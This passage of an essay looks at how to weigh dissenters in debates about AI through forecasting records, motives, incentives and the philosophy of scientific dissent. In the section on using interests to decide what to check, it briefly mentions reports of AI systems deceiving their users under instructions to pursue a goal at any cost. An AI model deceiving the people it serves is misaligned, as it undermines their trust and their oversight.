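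Musk has said that he aims for dates he has an even chance of meeting. If he had done so, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of seven or fewer successes in 43 would be about 1 in 220,000. The outcomes are not independent, since many concern the same cars and rockets, but that probably can't explain such a large gap. Greenberg and M. also worry that journalists remember Musk's failures better than his successes. For him to have been right half the time, their search would have had to miss at least 29 correct predictions, even if it missed no wrong ones.

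This scoring counts a late success as a failure, so readers who know Musk's record can reasonably distrust his dates while still thinking that some of his predictions will eventually come true. The difficulty of his predictions also matters, since a 16 percent success rate would be excellent for long shots.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) checks prominent predictions about AI against what happened. By September 2026, five of its eleven predictions had been settled, and one was correct. That was Yudkowsky's bet against Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four wrong predictions were Hinton's on radiologists, Amodei's on code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions are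 too few to say much about AI forecasts in general, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than most.

### Lucky guesses and padded scores

Suppose 1,000 people each make one long-shot prediction. Of these, 990 are guessing, each with a 2 percent chance of being right. The other ten have insight and a 30 percent chance each. About 20 guessers and three people with insight will be right. Journalists may interview these 23 as people who saw it coming and ignore the 977 who were wrong. Only 13 percent of the people interviewed would have had any insight.

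If everyone makes a second prediction of the same kind, an average of 0.4 guessers and 0.9 people with insight will be right both times, so someone who succeeds twice has a 69 percent chance of having real insight. A second success is therefore much stronger evidence of insight than even a vivid account of how the person foresaw the first.

A successful prediction is weaker evidence of good judgment if the person also made many others. Suppose 990 people each make ten independent guesses, and each guess has a 2% chance of being right. About 181 of them will have at least one success, and about 16 will have two or more. Before giving a dissenter credit for a famous success, an observer should find out how many other predictions they made.

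People can also pad their records with easy questions. Suppose Carla and Dev both forecast ten hard questions about AI. Carla always gives 80 percent to one answer and is right on eight of the ten, so her average Brier score is 0.32. Dev has no idea and always says 50 percent, so his is 0.50. Dev then answers 90 easy questions, such as whether Google will still exist next month, with 99 percent confidence, and gets one wrong. His average over all 100 questions is 0.07, which makes him look far better than Carla.

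A forecaster can build a good record by answering easy questions. Tournament researchers prevent this by comparing each forecaster with other people on the same question, so easy questions hardly matter because almost everyone does well on them. For a dissenter, it is natural to compare with the consensus. Suppose most experts give an event a 10 percent chance and a dissenter gives it 40. The dissenter scores better than the consensus if the event happens and worse if it doesn't.

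| | Dissenter's Brier score | Consensus's Brier score | Dissenter's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.72 | 1.62 | 0.90 |
| It does not happen | 0.32 | 0.02 | −0.30 |

Over many such questions, the dissenter will beat the consensus if the events happen more than 25 percent of the time. Someone can therefore be wrong about most of their bold predictions and still know more than the experts. A count of hits and misses, like those by Luu and Greenberg and M., hides this because it ignores how unlikely everyone else thought each event was.

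A dissenter's better accuracy takes a long time to show. Even if their 40 percent is exactly right, their average lead is only 0.18 per question, while luck typically moves the result on a single question by about 0.59. Their total lead reaches twice the typical effect of luck only after about 43 independent questions. Hardly any public dissenters have given that many dated probabilities on AI. Those who have were mostly answering short-run questions, and accuracy on such questions had almost no link with views on extinction risk in the 2022 tournament.

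### Whether being right about one unpopular view carries over

Dissenters often ask for credit because they were right about something else when most people were wrong. Yudkowsky has argued that they can deserve it. He expects people with many unpopular views to include a smaller group whose unpopular views tend to be true, which he calls the "correct contrarian cluster". One could find its members by polling people on disputes with clear answers, and then see what they think about open disputes.

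In Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness*, Scott Alexander compares this factor to general intelligence, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. His example is the claim that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture, once a fringe view that later won wide support. If the factor exists, economists who believed the claim early should also be slightly better at economics.

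Alexander argues that only departures from expert opinion should count, because people who agree with the experts on everything will get most answers right without any special insight. He adds that a general factor of correctness may just be intelligence or education. It may also exist only at the bottom of the scale, among people who believe in both Bigfoot and astrology, in which case it would not help anyone find people who are better than average.

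His own evidence is weak. Among readers of the rationalist forum Less Wrong, better-calibrated people were slightly more likely to hold certain opinions, such as belief in global warming, but the correlations were only 0.06 to 0.13. He was more impressed by the superforecasters, and wanted to know whether they would also do well on subjects other than world affairs.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 17 superforecasters and 1,284 ordinary participants to predict ten figures for the end of the month, including temperatures, share prices, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The superforecasters had earned that title in a tournament years earlier, and they were still clearly more accurate on the main measure. But they spent a median of 135 minutes on the task, compared with about 40 for the others, so some of their advantage may have come from extra effort.

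None of this shows that people who were right against the majority once are likely to be right against it again, since good forecasters mostly stay close to the average forecast. Stanovich and Toplak's conspiracy study is more relevant. It found that people with a taste for dissent believed true and false conspiracy theories equally readily. Individual dissenters also have mixed records. Hinton was right about neural networks and wrong about radiologists, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Linus Pauling thought that enormous doses of vitamin C would solve people's health problems.

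People also disagree about which contrarian views are correct. Yudkowsky would identify correct contrarians partly by their acceptance of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which many physicists reject. Someone with a different list of clear answers would pick out a different group of people. A dissenter's earlier success against the majority is therefore a reason to read their new argument, and a stronger one if the observer has also looked for their earlier failures.

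### What can stand in for a record

Many disputes about AI will not be settled for years, so forecasts about them can't be scored yet. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, the best substitute for a score was how close a person's forecasts were to the crowd's average, because the average is usually accurate. But this measure is no use for judging dissenters, since it rates everyone who disagrees with the crowd poorly, including those who will turn out to be right.

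*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can choose a minority's answer over the majority's. People answer a question and predict how others will answer it. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which Prelec and colleagues call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is not, but most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city. Those who say no have usually heard that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60 percent of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90 percent would if it were yes. Suppose also that everyone knows these rates, starts out thinking the answers are equally likely, and then updates on their own answer. For someone who says yes, the chance that Philadelphia is the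 capital is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent, so that person expects 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent of people to say yes. The table shows the result for 100 people.

| Answer | People | Chance they give that Philadelphia is the capital | Share of "yes" answers they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 60% | 78% |
| No | 40 | 20% | 66% |

On average, respondents expect about 27 percent of people to say no, but 40 percent do. That makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. The minority knows something the majority does not, and also knows that most people will disagree.

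Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions, which included state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks, and skin lesions that dermatologists had to classify as benign or malignant. The method made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge.

The method can only find the answer that best fits what the respondents know, so it will fail if the evidence they all have is misleading. Contrarians could also manipulate it by predicting that almost nobody will share their view, although Prelec and colleagues describe payments that reward honest answers. The method can also favour fringe beliefs. If 10 percent of people think that an AI company is secretly run by its own chatbot, and the public expects only 5 percent to think so, the method will pick the false answer because it is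 more popular than predicted. In a well-publicised dispute, where everyone has seen polls of expert opinion, predictions will be close to the actual votes, so comparing them will reveal little.

Karger and colleagues tested another substitute, *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of other skilled people. They randomly assigned the ordinary participants to three groups. The first group's prizes went to those closest to the real outcomes, and the second group's went to those closest to the superforecasters' answers. The third group received prizes at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both beat the third. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

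In one experiment, people tried about as hard when they were judged by a panel of good forecasters as when they were judged by actual outcomes. The experiment does not show that the panel can pick out the most accurate individuals. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still propose the method for questions about human extinction, though they allow that it may help only with planning one to five years ahead.

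Reciprocal scoring could also test whether dissenters understand the people they disagree with. A doubter who can accurately predict what worried researchers will say about a new AI system has at least grasped their view, and a worried researcher could try the same with doubters. But the method gives dissenters a reason to hide what they think. Karger and colleagues point out that forecasters who know something others don't will earn more by ignoring it. They suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. That works for facts that other people can look up. But a dissenter who is right early may have the same facts as everyone else and interpret them differently, and a larger team would not help with that.

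## Judging dissenters by their motives

A record of scored predictions takes years to build, but an observer can ask today what a dissenter gains by dissenting. If someone would make a claim whether or not it was true, their making it is no evidence for it. Motivated contrarians are by definition such people, so knowing what a dissenter gains should help an observer decide how much weight to give their word.

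Suppose, with invented numbers, that a salesman praises 99 percent of the good AI products he sells and 90 percent of the bad ones. His praise has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so it is almost no evidence that a product is good. He criticises 1 percent of the good products and 10 percent of the bad ones, so his criticism has a ratio of 10 and is much stronger evidence that a product is bad. A critic whose readers pay for debunking has the opposite bias, so her praise is much stronger evidence than her scorn.

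Discounting a self-interested person's word only removes the support it would have given their claim. If the claim had a 5 percent chance of being true before they made it, it still has about a 5 percent chance afterwards.

### How experiments isolate motivated reasoning

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people who want to reach a particular conclusion look for reasons that would persuade an impartial listener, and reach it only if they find enough of them. A motivated reasoner can therefore be sincere and well read.

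Motivated reasoning is hard to prove. In one of Kunda's experiments, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that caffeine was bad for women's health. They may have wanted to keep drinking coffee, but they had also drunk it for years without obvious harm, which is a sensible reason for doubt. Similarly, someone who has watched AI products disappoint for a decade may reasonably distrust the next success story more than a newcomer does.

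The economist Michael Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by giving people messages from which a rational person could learn nothing. In June 2018 he recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the answers of the 987 who passed checks of attention and understanding. In one question, he told participants that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016. They gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

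Suppose a participant answers 50. The participant then sees a message that the true answer is greater than 50. The message comes at random from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. The participant estimates how likely it is that the message came from True News, and a good estimate gives them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 50 should expect each source to say "greater" half the time. So

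likelihood ratio = chance that True News says "greater" / chance that Fake News says "greater" = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

The message contains no information about its source, so the participant should give the same estimate whether it reads "greater" or "less". But a Republican might prefer to hear that crime rose under Obama, and a Democrat that it fell.

Across nine political topics, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Education, age, income and sex made little difference once Thaler controlled for party. He repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same result.

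Participants also trusted the false messages 6 points more than the true ones. Their guesses already tended to err in the direction they preferred, so a true message corrected the error and a false one reinforced it. They did not trust false messages more on neutral subjects.

These effects are moderate. Welcome messages got an average rating of about 62 percent and unwelcome ones about 53 percent, so the odds were about one and a half times as high for welcome messages. A partisan's odds therefore differ from a neutral reader's by a factor of roughly 1.2 in one direction or the other. A test result that is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false easily outweighs that bias. But ten ambiguous reports, each biased by that factor in the same direction, would shift the odds about sixfold. Motives are therefore likely to distort arguments about the long-run effects of AI more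 than arguments about whether a system can pass a particular exam.

Thaler's topics did not include AI, and people may feel less loyalty to a view of AI than to a political party. Only three of the eight earlier experiments he lists found that people learned more from good news than from bad. Some psychologists think that people believe false stories mainly because they don't think hard about them. Laziness alone would not explain why Thaler's participants favoured their own side, but it may explain more of what people believe outside the laboratory.

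### Do some people simply like to dissent?

Party loyalty gives people a particular conclusion to defend, whereas a motivated contrarian might simply enjoy disagreeing. Psychologists have studied two traits that could produce this. *Need for uniqueness* is the wish to be different from other people, and *reactance* is the unpleasant urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom.

Holding an unpopular belief could satisfy a need to feel unique. *The relation of individual and collective narcissism and belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories* found that people with an inflated view of themselves were more likely to believe these theories only if they also had a strong need to feel unique. But *The usual suspects*, which measured several motives and styles of thinking, found only a weak link between need for uniqueness and belief in conspiracy theories.

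The evidence on reactance is similarly mixed. In *The Psychology of COVID-19 Booster Hesitancy, Acceptance and Resistance in Australia*, reactance was the largest psychological difference between people who accepted vaccines and people who refused them, but this does not show that telling people what to think turns them against it. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a study of attitudes to vaccination, found that people who read that scientists agreed felt more reactance than people who did not, but found no evidence that this feeling was related to changes in their attitudes.

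The best-known research on people who reject a scientific consensus is about their confidence. In 2022 Nicholas Light and colleagues published five studies of American adults, which Dolan (2022) describes in *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest*. In the first two, the researchers randomly assigned each of 3,249 participants one of seven issues: climate change, genetically modified food, nuclear power, vaccination, evolution, the Big Bang or homeopathy. Participants said how strongly they supported or opposed the consensus, rated their own understanding from 1 to 7, and answered 34 true-or-false questions on general science, such as whether all insects have eight legs. People who opposed the consensus more strongly tended to rate their understanding higher and score lower on the questions.

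The test left out questions on the disputed issues, because including them would have counted disagreement as ignorance. In a third study, 1,173 people could bet that they had scored above average. Marginal Revolution's *Confidently Wrong* (2025) points out that opponents of the consensus were more willing to bet, and lost money, so they seem to have believed what they said about themselves. The last two studies, with 501 and 695 people, found the same pattern for COVID-19 vaccines and for measures against the disease.

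The study did not cover AI. The pattern also did not appear for three of the topics studied, climate change, evolution and the Big Bang, according to Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*. Light suggests that people may think less about their own knowledge when their political or religious group already has a strong view. If so, the pattern may fade as attitudes to AI become a mark of political loyalty.

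These participants were not necessarily contrarian by temperament either. An overlapping team had earlier surveyed more than 2,000 American and European adults about genetically modified food. Penn Almanac's *Strongest critics of GMOs know less* reports that the fiercest opponents again thought they knew the most and scored lowest, but that over 90 percent of all participants had some concern about such food. The opponents disagreed with scientists but largely agreed with the public. Someone who says that AI is overrated, or that it threatens humanity, may likewise hold a view that is unusual among researchers but common among the people they know.

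McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, challenge the idea that doubters are ignorant and overconfident. Many studies measure overconfidence by subtracting people's test scores from their ratings of themselves. McIntosh and colleagues show why this is misleading, using a survey in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about COVID-19. The bottom quarter scored about 35 percent and the top quarter about 55 percent, but both rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. Subtraction makes the bottom quarter look overconfident by 35 points and the top quarter by 15, though neither group judged its own ability better than the other.

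In one study, researchers asked 537 British adults how sure they were of each answer on a 30-question test. People who were more sceptical about COVID-19 knew somewhat less and were also slightly less confident (a correlation of −0.12). Doubts about government policy differed from doubts about vaccines. After the researchers controlled for other kinds of scepticism, people who thought the restrictions were excessive knew slightly more than others.

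McIntosh and colleagues cite Light's paper among those that relied on flawed measures. But Light's team also found, without subtracting one score from another, that opponents rated their own understanding higher and scored lower. The two teams may have studied different people, since only 21 of the 537 British participants leaned towards scepticism overall. They also asked different questions, and someone may be unsure about individual facts yet confident of understanding the subject.

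Confidence isn't unique to dissenters. In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 2,050 British adults and found that strong supporters and strong opponents of genetic science both thought they understood it well, but only the supporters' confidence was justified. The correlation between strength of view and self-rated understanding was 0.24 on one question and 0.30 on another.

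An observer can borrow Light's method by checking whether a commentator gets undisputed facts about AI right, such as how developers train a chatbot or what a well-known test measures. The same questions should be put to confident supporters and critics of AI alike.

### Who gains from which claims about AI

Money and loyalty pull people in many directions in arguments about AI, and not only towards dissent.

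| Who | What they may gain | What to check harder | What would be more telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and investors at AI companies | Higher pay, share prices and status if people expect rapid progress | Claims that a product works or that its risks are under control | Admitting that a product has stalled or is unsafe |
| Critics with paying audiences | Subscriptions, speaking fees and attention when AI fails | Reports of blunders, and claims that progress has stopped | Praising a system their readers dislike |
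| Campaigners and writers who warn of disaster | Donations, readers and influence when people are afraid | Reports of dangerous behaviour by AI systems | Publicising a reassuring safety test |
| Researchers | Grants for their own method or problem | Claims that the rival method is a dead end, or that their own problem is urgent | Saying that their problem is close to solved |
| People whose work AI could replace | Comfort, and a better position in bargaining | Claims that AI could never do their job | Saying that it already does part of the job well |

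The same financial interest can give a company reasons both to warn about AI and to play down its risks. Warnings may lose the company money if they bring strict regulation, but they also advertise how powerful its products are, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more. Because the interest could explain either a warning or a reassurance, an observer can't use it to judge either one.

People can be loyal to a position without having money at stake. A commenter on the Econlib post against becoming a contrarian observed that dissenters can gain a circle of friends who all feel special, and that such circles impose their own beliefs. A researcher at an AI company and a campaigner who wants to stop the company may each lose friends by conceding a point to the other.

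### How an audience hardens a position

A writer's incentives can change even if their opinions do not. Suppose a newsletter about AI begins with 1,000 paying readers, of whom 200 are firm doubters and 800 have no strong view. Each month the writer publishes a critical column, and 10 percent of the neutral readers and 1 percent of the doubters cancel. After two years, about 64 neutral readers and 157 doubters remain.

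Suppose one doubter in five would cancel if the writer published a column praising an AI system. In the first month, the writer would have lost 40 of 1,000 readers, or 4 percent. After two years, the writer would lose 31 of 221, or 14 percent. New subscribers would probably make this worse, since people who join like the columns. The same would happen to a newsletter that predicted catastrophe or promised riches from AI.

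Nobody in this example has lied, and the writer may not notice the change. The Econlib post argues that competition from rival pundits adds to the pressure, but it offers no data, and some writers surely resist. An observer can compare a writer's early and recent work to see whether concessions have become rarer while the evidence has become more mixed.

### How motives enter the argument

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discusses the motives of people who doubt that AI is dangerous. He works on AI safety and believes the danger is extreme. He says that many "deniers" call themselves AI risk sceptics, and compares them with people who deny climate change. One cause he lists for their doubt is a conflict of interest, since researchers and executives whose careers, funding and stock options depend on building AI will find it hard to accept that their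 product may be unsafe. He cites tobacco companies' assurances that cigarettes were safe, and Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it.

Yampolskiy also reports that after he and a co-author wrote about people who might deliberately build harmful AI, some senior researchers contacted them, worried about how such a publication might affect funding for AI research. This is rare direct evidence that funding was on some researchers' minds, though a person can worry about funding and still sincerely think a warning mistaken.

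His view of sceptics is more careful than the word "denier" suggests. He calls them smart and ethical people, and separates *intellectual scepticism*, which aims at understanding, from *politicised scepticism*, which has other aims. He reserves the label of outright denial for people who see no risk even in existing systems, and accepts "scepticism" as a fair name for doubts about future superhuman machines, because nobody can test those yet.

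Even so, he prejudges some of the dispute by his choice of terms. He defines sceptics as people who doubt the consensus of the AI safety community, which people often join because they are already worried. He also includes, under "biased objections", the observation that most AI researchers are not worried. That observation is evidence about expert opinion whatever a speaker's motive for mentioning it, but readers who accept the label may never weigh it.

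Skeptics of AI risk also judge their opponents by their motives. Yampolskiy collects descriptions of people who worry about AI, who are called "fearmongers" and "crypto-religious" and accused of opportunism. His own argument about funding also applies to his field, which attracts more money when people believe that AI is dangerous. An observer learns nothing about AI from either side's accusations.

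### Objections and replies

Outsiders can't see motives, and arguments are a poor guide to them. *Psychological profiles of anti-vaccination argument endorsement* (Holford, Fasce and colleagues, 2023) uses a list of 11 psychological motives thought to lie behind arguments against vaccines. In two British samples totalling 1,250 people, those who endorsed an argument tied to one motive tended to endorse arguments tied to the others. So a person who repeats a distrustful argument may not be driven by distrust. Interests are easier to observe, because outsiders can often find out who employs or funds a commentator and whether they sell a newsletter, but an interest shows only that a motive is possible.

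Nearly everyone in the debate also has something to gain from their position. If that is true of 90 percent of the dissenters who are right and 95 percent of those who are wrong, then learning that a dissenter has something to gain has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, which would lower a 5 percent chance of being right to about 4.75 percent. Large differences in how much people stand to gain might be more informative, but nobody has measured whether they are in debates about AI.

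People with a stake in a debate are often the best informed about it. Employees of AI companies see systems before the public does, and whether their leaders have forecast near-term progress well is separate from whether they profit from it. A stake can also result from a belief. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will transform the economy may buy shares or join an AI company, and someone who expects a crash may bet on one. When Caplan and Barnett bet on exam results, each gained a $500 interest in being right, yet the bet made their sincerity more credible. An observer should find out whether the belief or the stake came first.

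A bad motive does not make a claim false, and some philosophers object to sorting dissenters by their character at all. Observers' own preferences can also easily bias how they judge a dissenter's motives. Participants in Thaler's study distrusted unwelcome messages that gave them no reason for distrust. Readers who dislike a conclusion about AI will similarly find it easy to notice who funded it, but will seldom check who funded one they like.

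### Using interests to decide what to check

Knowing a speaker's interests still helps an observer with limited time decide which statements to check first and what kind of mistake to look for. When a company announces a record score, the observer can find out who ran the test and whether the system had seen the questions beforehand. A critic's example of a blunder may come from an old version of the system or be one failure in many attempts. When a campaigner describes an AI system deceiving its users, researchers may have instructed it to pursue a goal at any cost. If the statement holds up when checked, the speaker's interest is no longer a reason to doubt it.

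A pattern of errors is better evidence of bias than any single interest, because people's mistakes tend to favour their own side, as Thaler's result about false messages suggests. Suppose an observer checks 30 of a commentator's factual statements against the original sources and finds eight errors. If the errors were independent and equally likely to flatter either side, the chance that all eight would flatter the same side is 2 × 0.5⁸, or 1 in 128. With only two errors, it would be 1 in 2.

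The observer has to choose which statements to check before knowing which are wrong, since critics will readily supply a list of errors that all point one way. It also helps to choose statements about questions with clear answers, such as how many people took part in a study or what a company promised. Forecasts are better left out, because one mistaken theory can make a whole set of them wrong in the same direction.

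Eight errors that all favor one side do not prove a motive. The commentator may honestly misunderstand AI, or rely on a newspaper that does. But a reader should discount the ninth statement about as much whether the errors were honest or motivated.

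## Judging the argument and not the dissenter

All five approaches so far treat the dissenter as evidence about the claim. Examining the anomaly the dissenter points to, regardless of who they are, usually provides much stronger evidence. If a dissenter has a 5 percent chance of being right, learning that they make small revisions raises it to about 9 percent, and an above-median forecasting record raises it to about 15. Now suppose a dissenter reports that an AI system fails at some task, and a stranger repeats the test. Using invented numbers, the stranger would see the failure 90 percent of the time if it is real and 5 percent of the time if the dissenter made a mistake. Seeing the failure has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises the same 5 percent chance to about 49 percent.

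Sorting dissenters also leads observers to dismiss good claims. In the earlier example, an observer who insisted on two signs ignored 32 of the 50 people who were right. Observers who never ask who made a claim also can't reject it out of dislike for that person.

### Can anyone recognise damaging dissent?

Some philosophers have looked for a rule that would identify harmful dissent without needing to know the dissenter's motives. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) starts with an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes regulation, to pay scientists $10,000 for results contradicting the United Nations climate panel. The offer looks plainly wrong, but scientists often set out to get a particular result, and a wish for money or fame can lead them to try useful methods that others neglect. People who care only about money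 or politics probably do damage inquiry, but outsiders can seldom prove that someone has only those motives, and some climate sceptics are sincere.

Biddle and Leuschner therefore propose that dissent from a hypothesis damages inquiry if four things are all true:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
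- The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- Those risks fall largely on different people.

One example is bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen. About 90 percent of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm, but none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. This reduced the risk of a false alarm, which would hurt manufacturers, but increased the risk of missing a real danger to the public. It also broke a rule of toxicology that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing.

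Such dissent can slow science as well as harm health. After two critics published flawed attacks on a famous graph of past temperatures, a US congressman demanded that one of its creators, Michael Mann, hand over his computer code, details of his funding and much else. Mann had to get legal advice and lost research time. By contrast, Biddle and Leuschner think that equally poor research denying Einstein's theory of simultaneity would do little harm, because no powerful group would gain from promoting it.

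De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2018) argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* that the usual tests for harmful dissent, which look for bad faith, broken research standards and unfair shifting of risk, all fail.

Some dissenters do try to deceive, which is a reason to test for bad faith. Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, recalls a tobacco company memo that contained the line "doubt is our product". But dissent in bad faith can still expose a real mistake. A rule excluding people with financial interests would also exclude some defenders of the consensus. Furman, in a review of *The Fight against Doubt*, repeats two of the book's examples: Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former head of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, had investments in alternative energy.

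Whether a dissenter broke scientific standards seems a fairer test, because outsiders can inspect the research. But scientists often agree on a standard only because it is vague, and then dispute whether someone broke it, as when one group sees a signal where another sees noise. In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller answers that standards also limit how often a method may be wrong, and that some choices fall outside any reasonable limit. Many scientists accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5 percent of the time. A threshold of 6 percent would also have been sensible, but 45 percent would not. In Miller's example, an industry researcher fed genetically modified corn to ladybirds, and after eight days almost all of them were dead. In the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the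 corn safe.

This test holds up best of the three because it requires no assumptions about the researcher's motives. In AI, it would apply to a critic who tries forty questions on a chatbot and publishes only the one the chatbot got wrong, or to a company that runs a test forty times and publishes only its best score. But it will catch few sophisticated errors, and honest dissenters sometimes make crude ones.

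The argument for looking at who bears the risk is that people should not gain from a mistake while others are harmed by it. De Melo-Martín and Intemann point out that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who doubt childhood vaccines, act against the interests of drug companies, so Biddle and Leuschner's conditions miss them. Miller notes that this doesn't refute the conditions, which were meant to catch only some harmful dissent, but it makes them less useful. He would ask instead whether the risks fall fairly. But HIV deniers believe that the drugs cause the symptoms, so they think treatment imposes the unfair risk. Miller would adopt whichever side's view is more likely to rest on knowledge. That may work for a policymaker, but it doesn't help someone who hoped the test would show which side is right. The same problem arises in disputes about AI, where a person who thinks the danger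 is real sees haste as an unfair risk, while a person who doesn't may think that delay deprives patients of new medicines.

In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), de Melo-Martín and Intemann write that targeting dissent as an obstacle to policy is "both misguided and dangerous." They would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy, so that bad dissent has less effect. In *On the Political Costs of Scientific Dissent* (2019), Nash objects that leaving harmful dissent alone can also frighten people into silence. Elliott adds that rebuilding trust takes years, while journalists and officials have to decide now whom to take seriously. He thinks criteria like Miller's work in egregious cases but not in disputed ones.

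The failure of these tests is a strong reason not to ban or silence dissenters, because that requires a rule that rarely makes mistakes. It is a weaker reason to stop using signs of bad dissent. In another review of *The Fight Against Doubt*, Zamora Bonilla (2020) points out that people manage social life with loose concepts learned from examples, and may not need strict criteria here either. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 2 is too weak to define bad dissent, but it can help a reader decide what to look at first.

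### Why a field may need stubborn minorities

A research field may also benefit from dissenters whom a careful observer would not believe. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that most scientists work within a *paradigm*, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. When an experiment goes wrong, they suspect their own work before the paradigm. This is usually reasonable, because most anomalies turn out to be mistakes. A field changes its paradigm only when serious anomalies resist explanation and a rival is available, but somebody has to develop that rival while it still looks worse. Kuhn saw that if all scientists used the same rule to choose between theories, they would all switch at once, and nobody would have prepared the alternative.

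The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when it is rational to keep defending a theory against contrary evidence. Scientists protect the core of a theory by changing their other assumptions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it did not exist, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit. For Lakatos, it is reasonable to keep making such changes as long as they predict new facts and some of the predictions succeed. A research programme *degenerates* when its supporters only explain awkward results after they appear. However, he set no time limit, since a declining programme can recover,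 so stubborn supporters can always claim that a recovery is coming.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a field should divide its effort. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods, only one of which can work. If all ten choose the favoured method, they have a 60 percent chance of solving the problem. If eight choose it, their chance is 57 percent, and the two who try the unpopular method have a 15 percent chance, so the split raises the field's chance from 60 to 72 percent. Researchers who all backed the likelier method would never split up, but ambitious ones might. If those who succeed share a prize equally, each researcher can expect 6 percent of it when all ten use the favoured method. After the split, the two on the unpopular method can each expect 7.5 percent and the other eight about 7.1. A dissenter who wants fame can therefore be good for a field, although Biddle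 and Leuschner stress that Kitcher assumed such people also want the truth.

Early agreement can do lasting damage, as it did in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a researcher reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most of his colleagues gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial explanation around 1980 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

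Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, modeled how this happens. Four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one. Each uses the treatment they think is better, and only those who use the new one learn anything about it. Researchers A, B, C and D begin by giving the new treatment a 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent chance of being better, so C and D try it. It is better, but both happen to get discouraging results. Each such result is 40 percent likely if the new treatment is better and 60 percent likely if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds.

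| Researcher | Belief at the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If all four share their results, everyone drops below 50 percent and returns to the old treatment. Nobody tests the new one again, so nobody discovers the mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If D sees only her own result, she stays at about 56 percent and runs another experiment, which could reveal the mistake.

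In computer simulations of up to ten researchers, Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed fastest but were wrong most often. Groups in which people saw only their two neighbours' results were slower and more reliable. When only one person in a group of six was still testing the better option, that person was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round if the group was highly connected.

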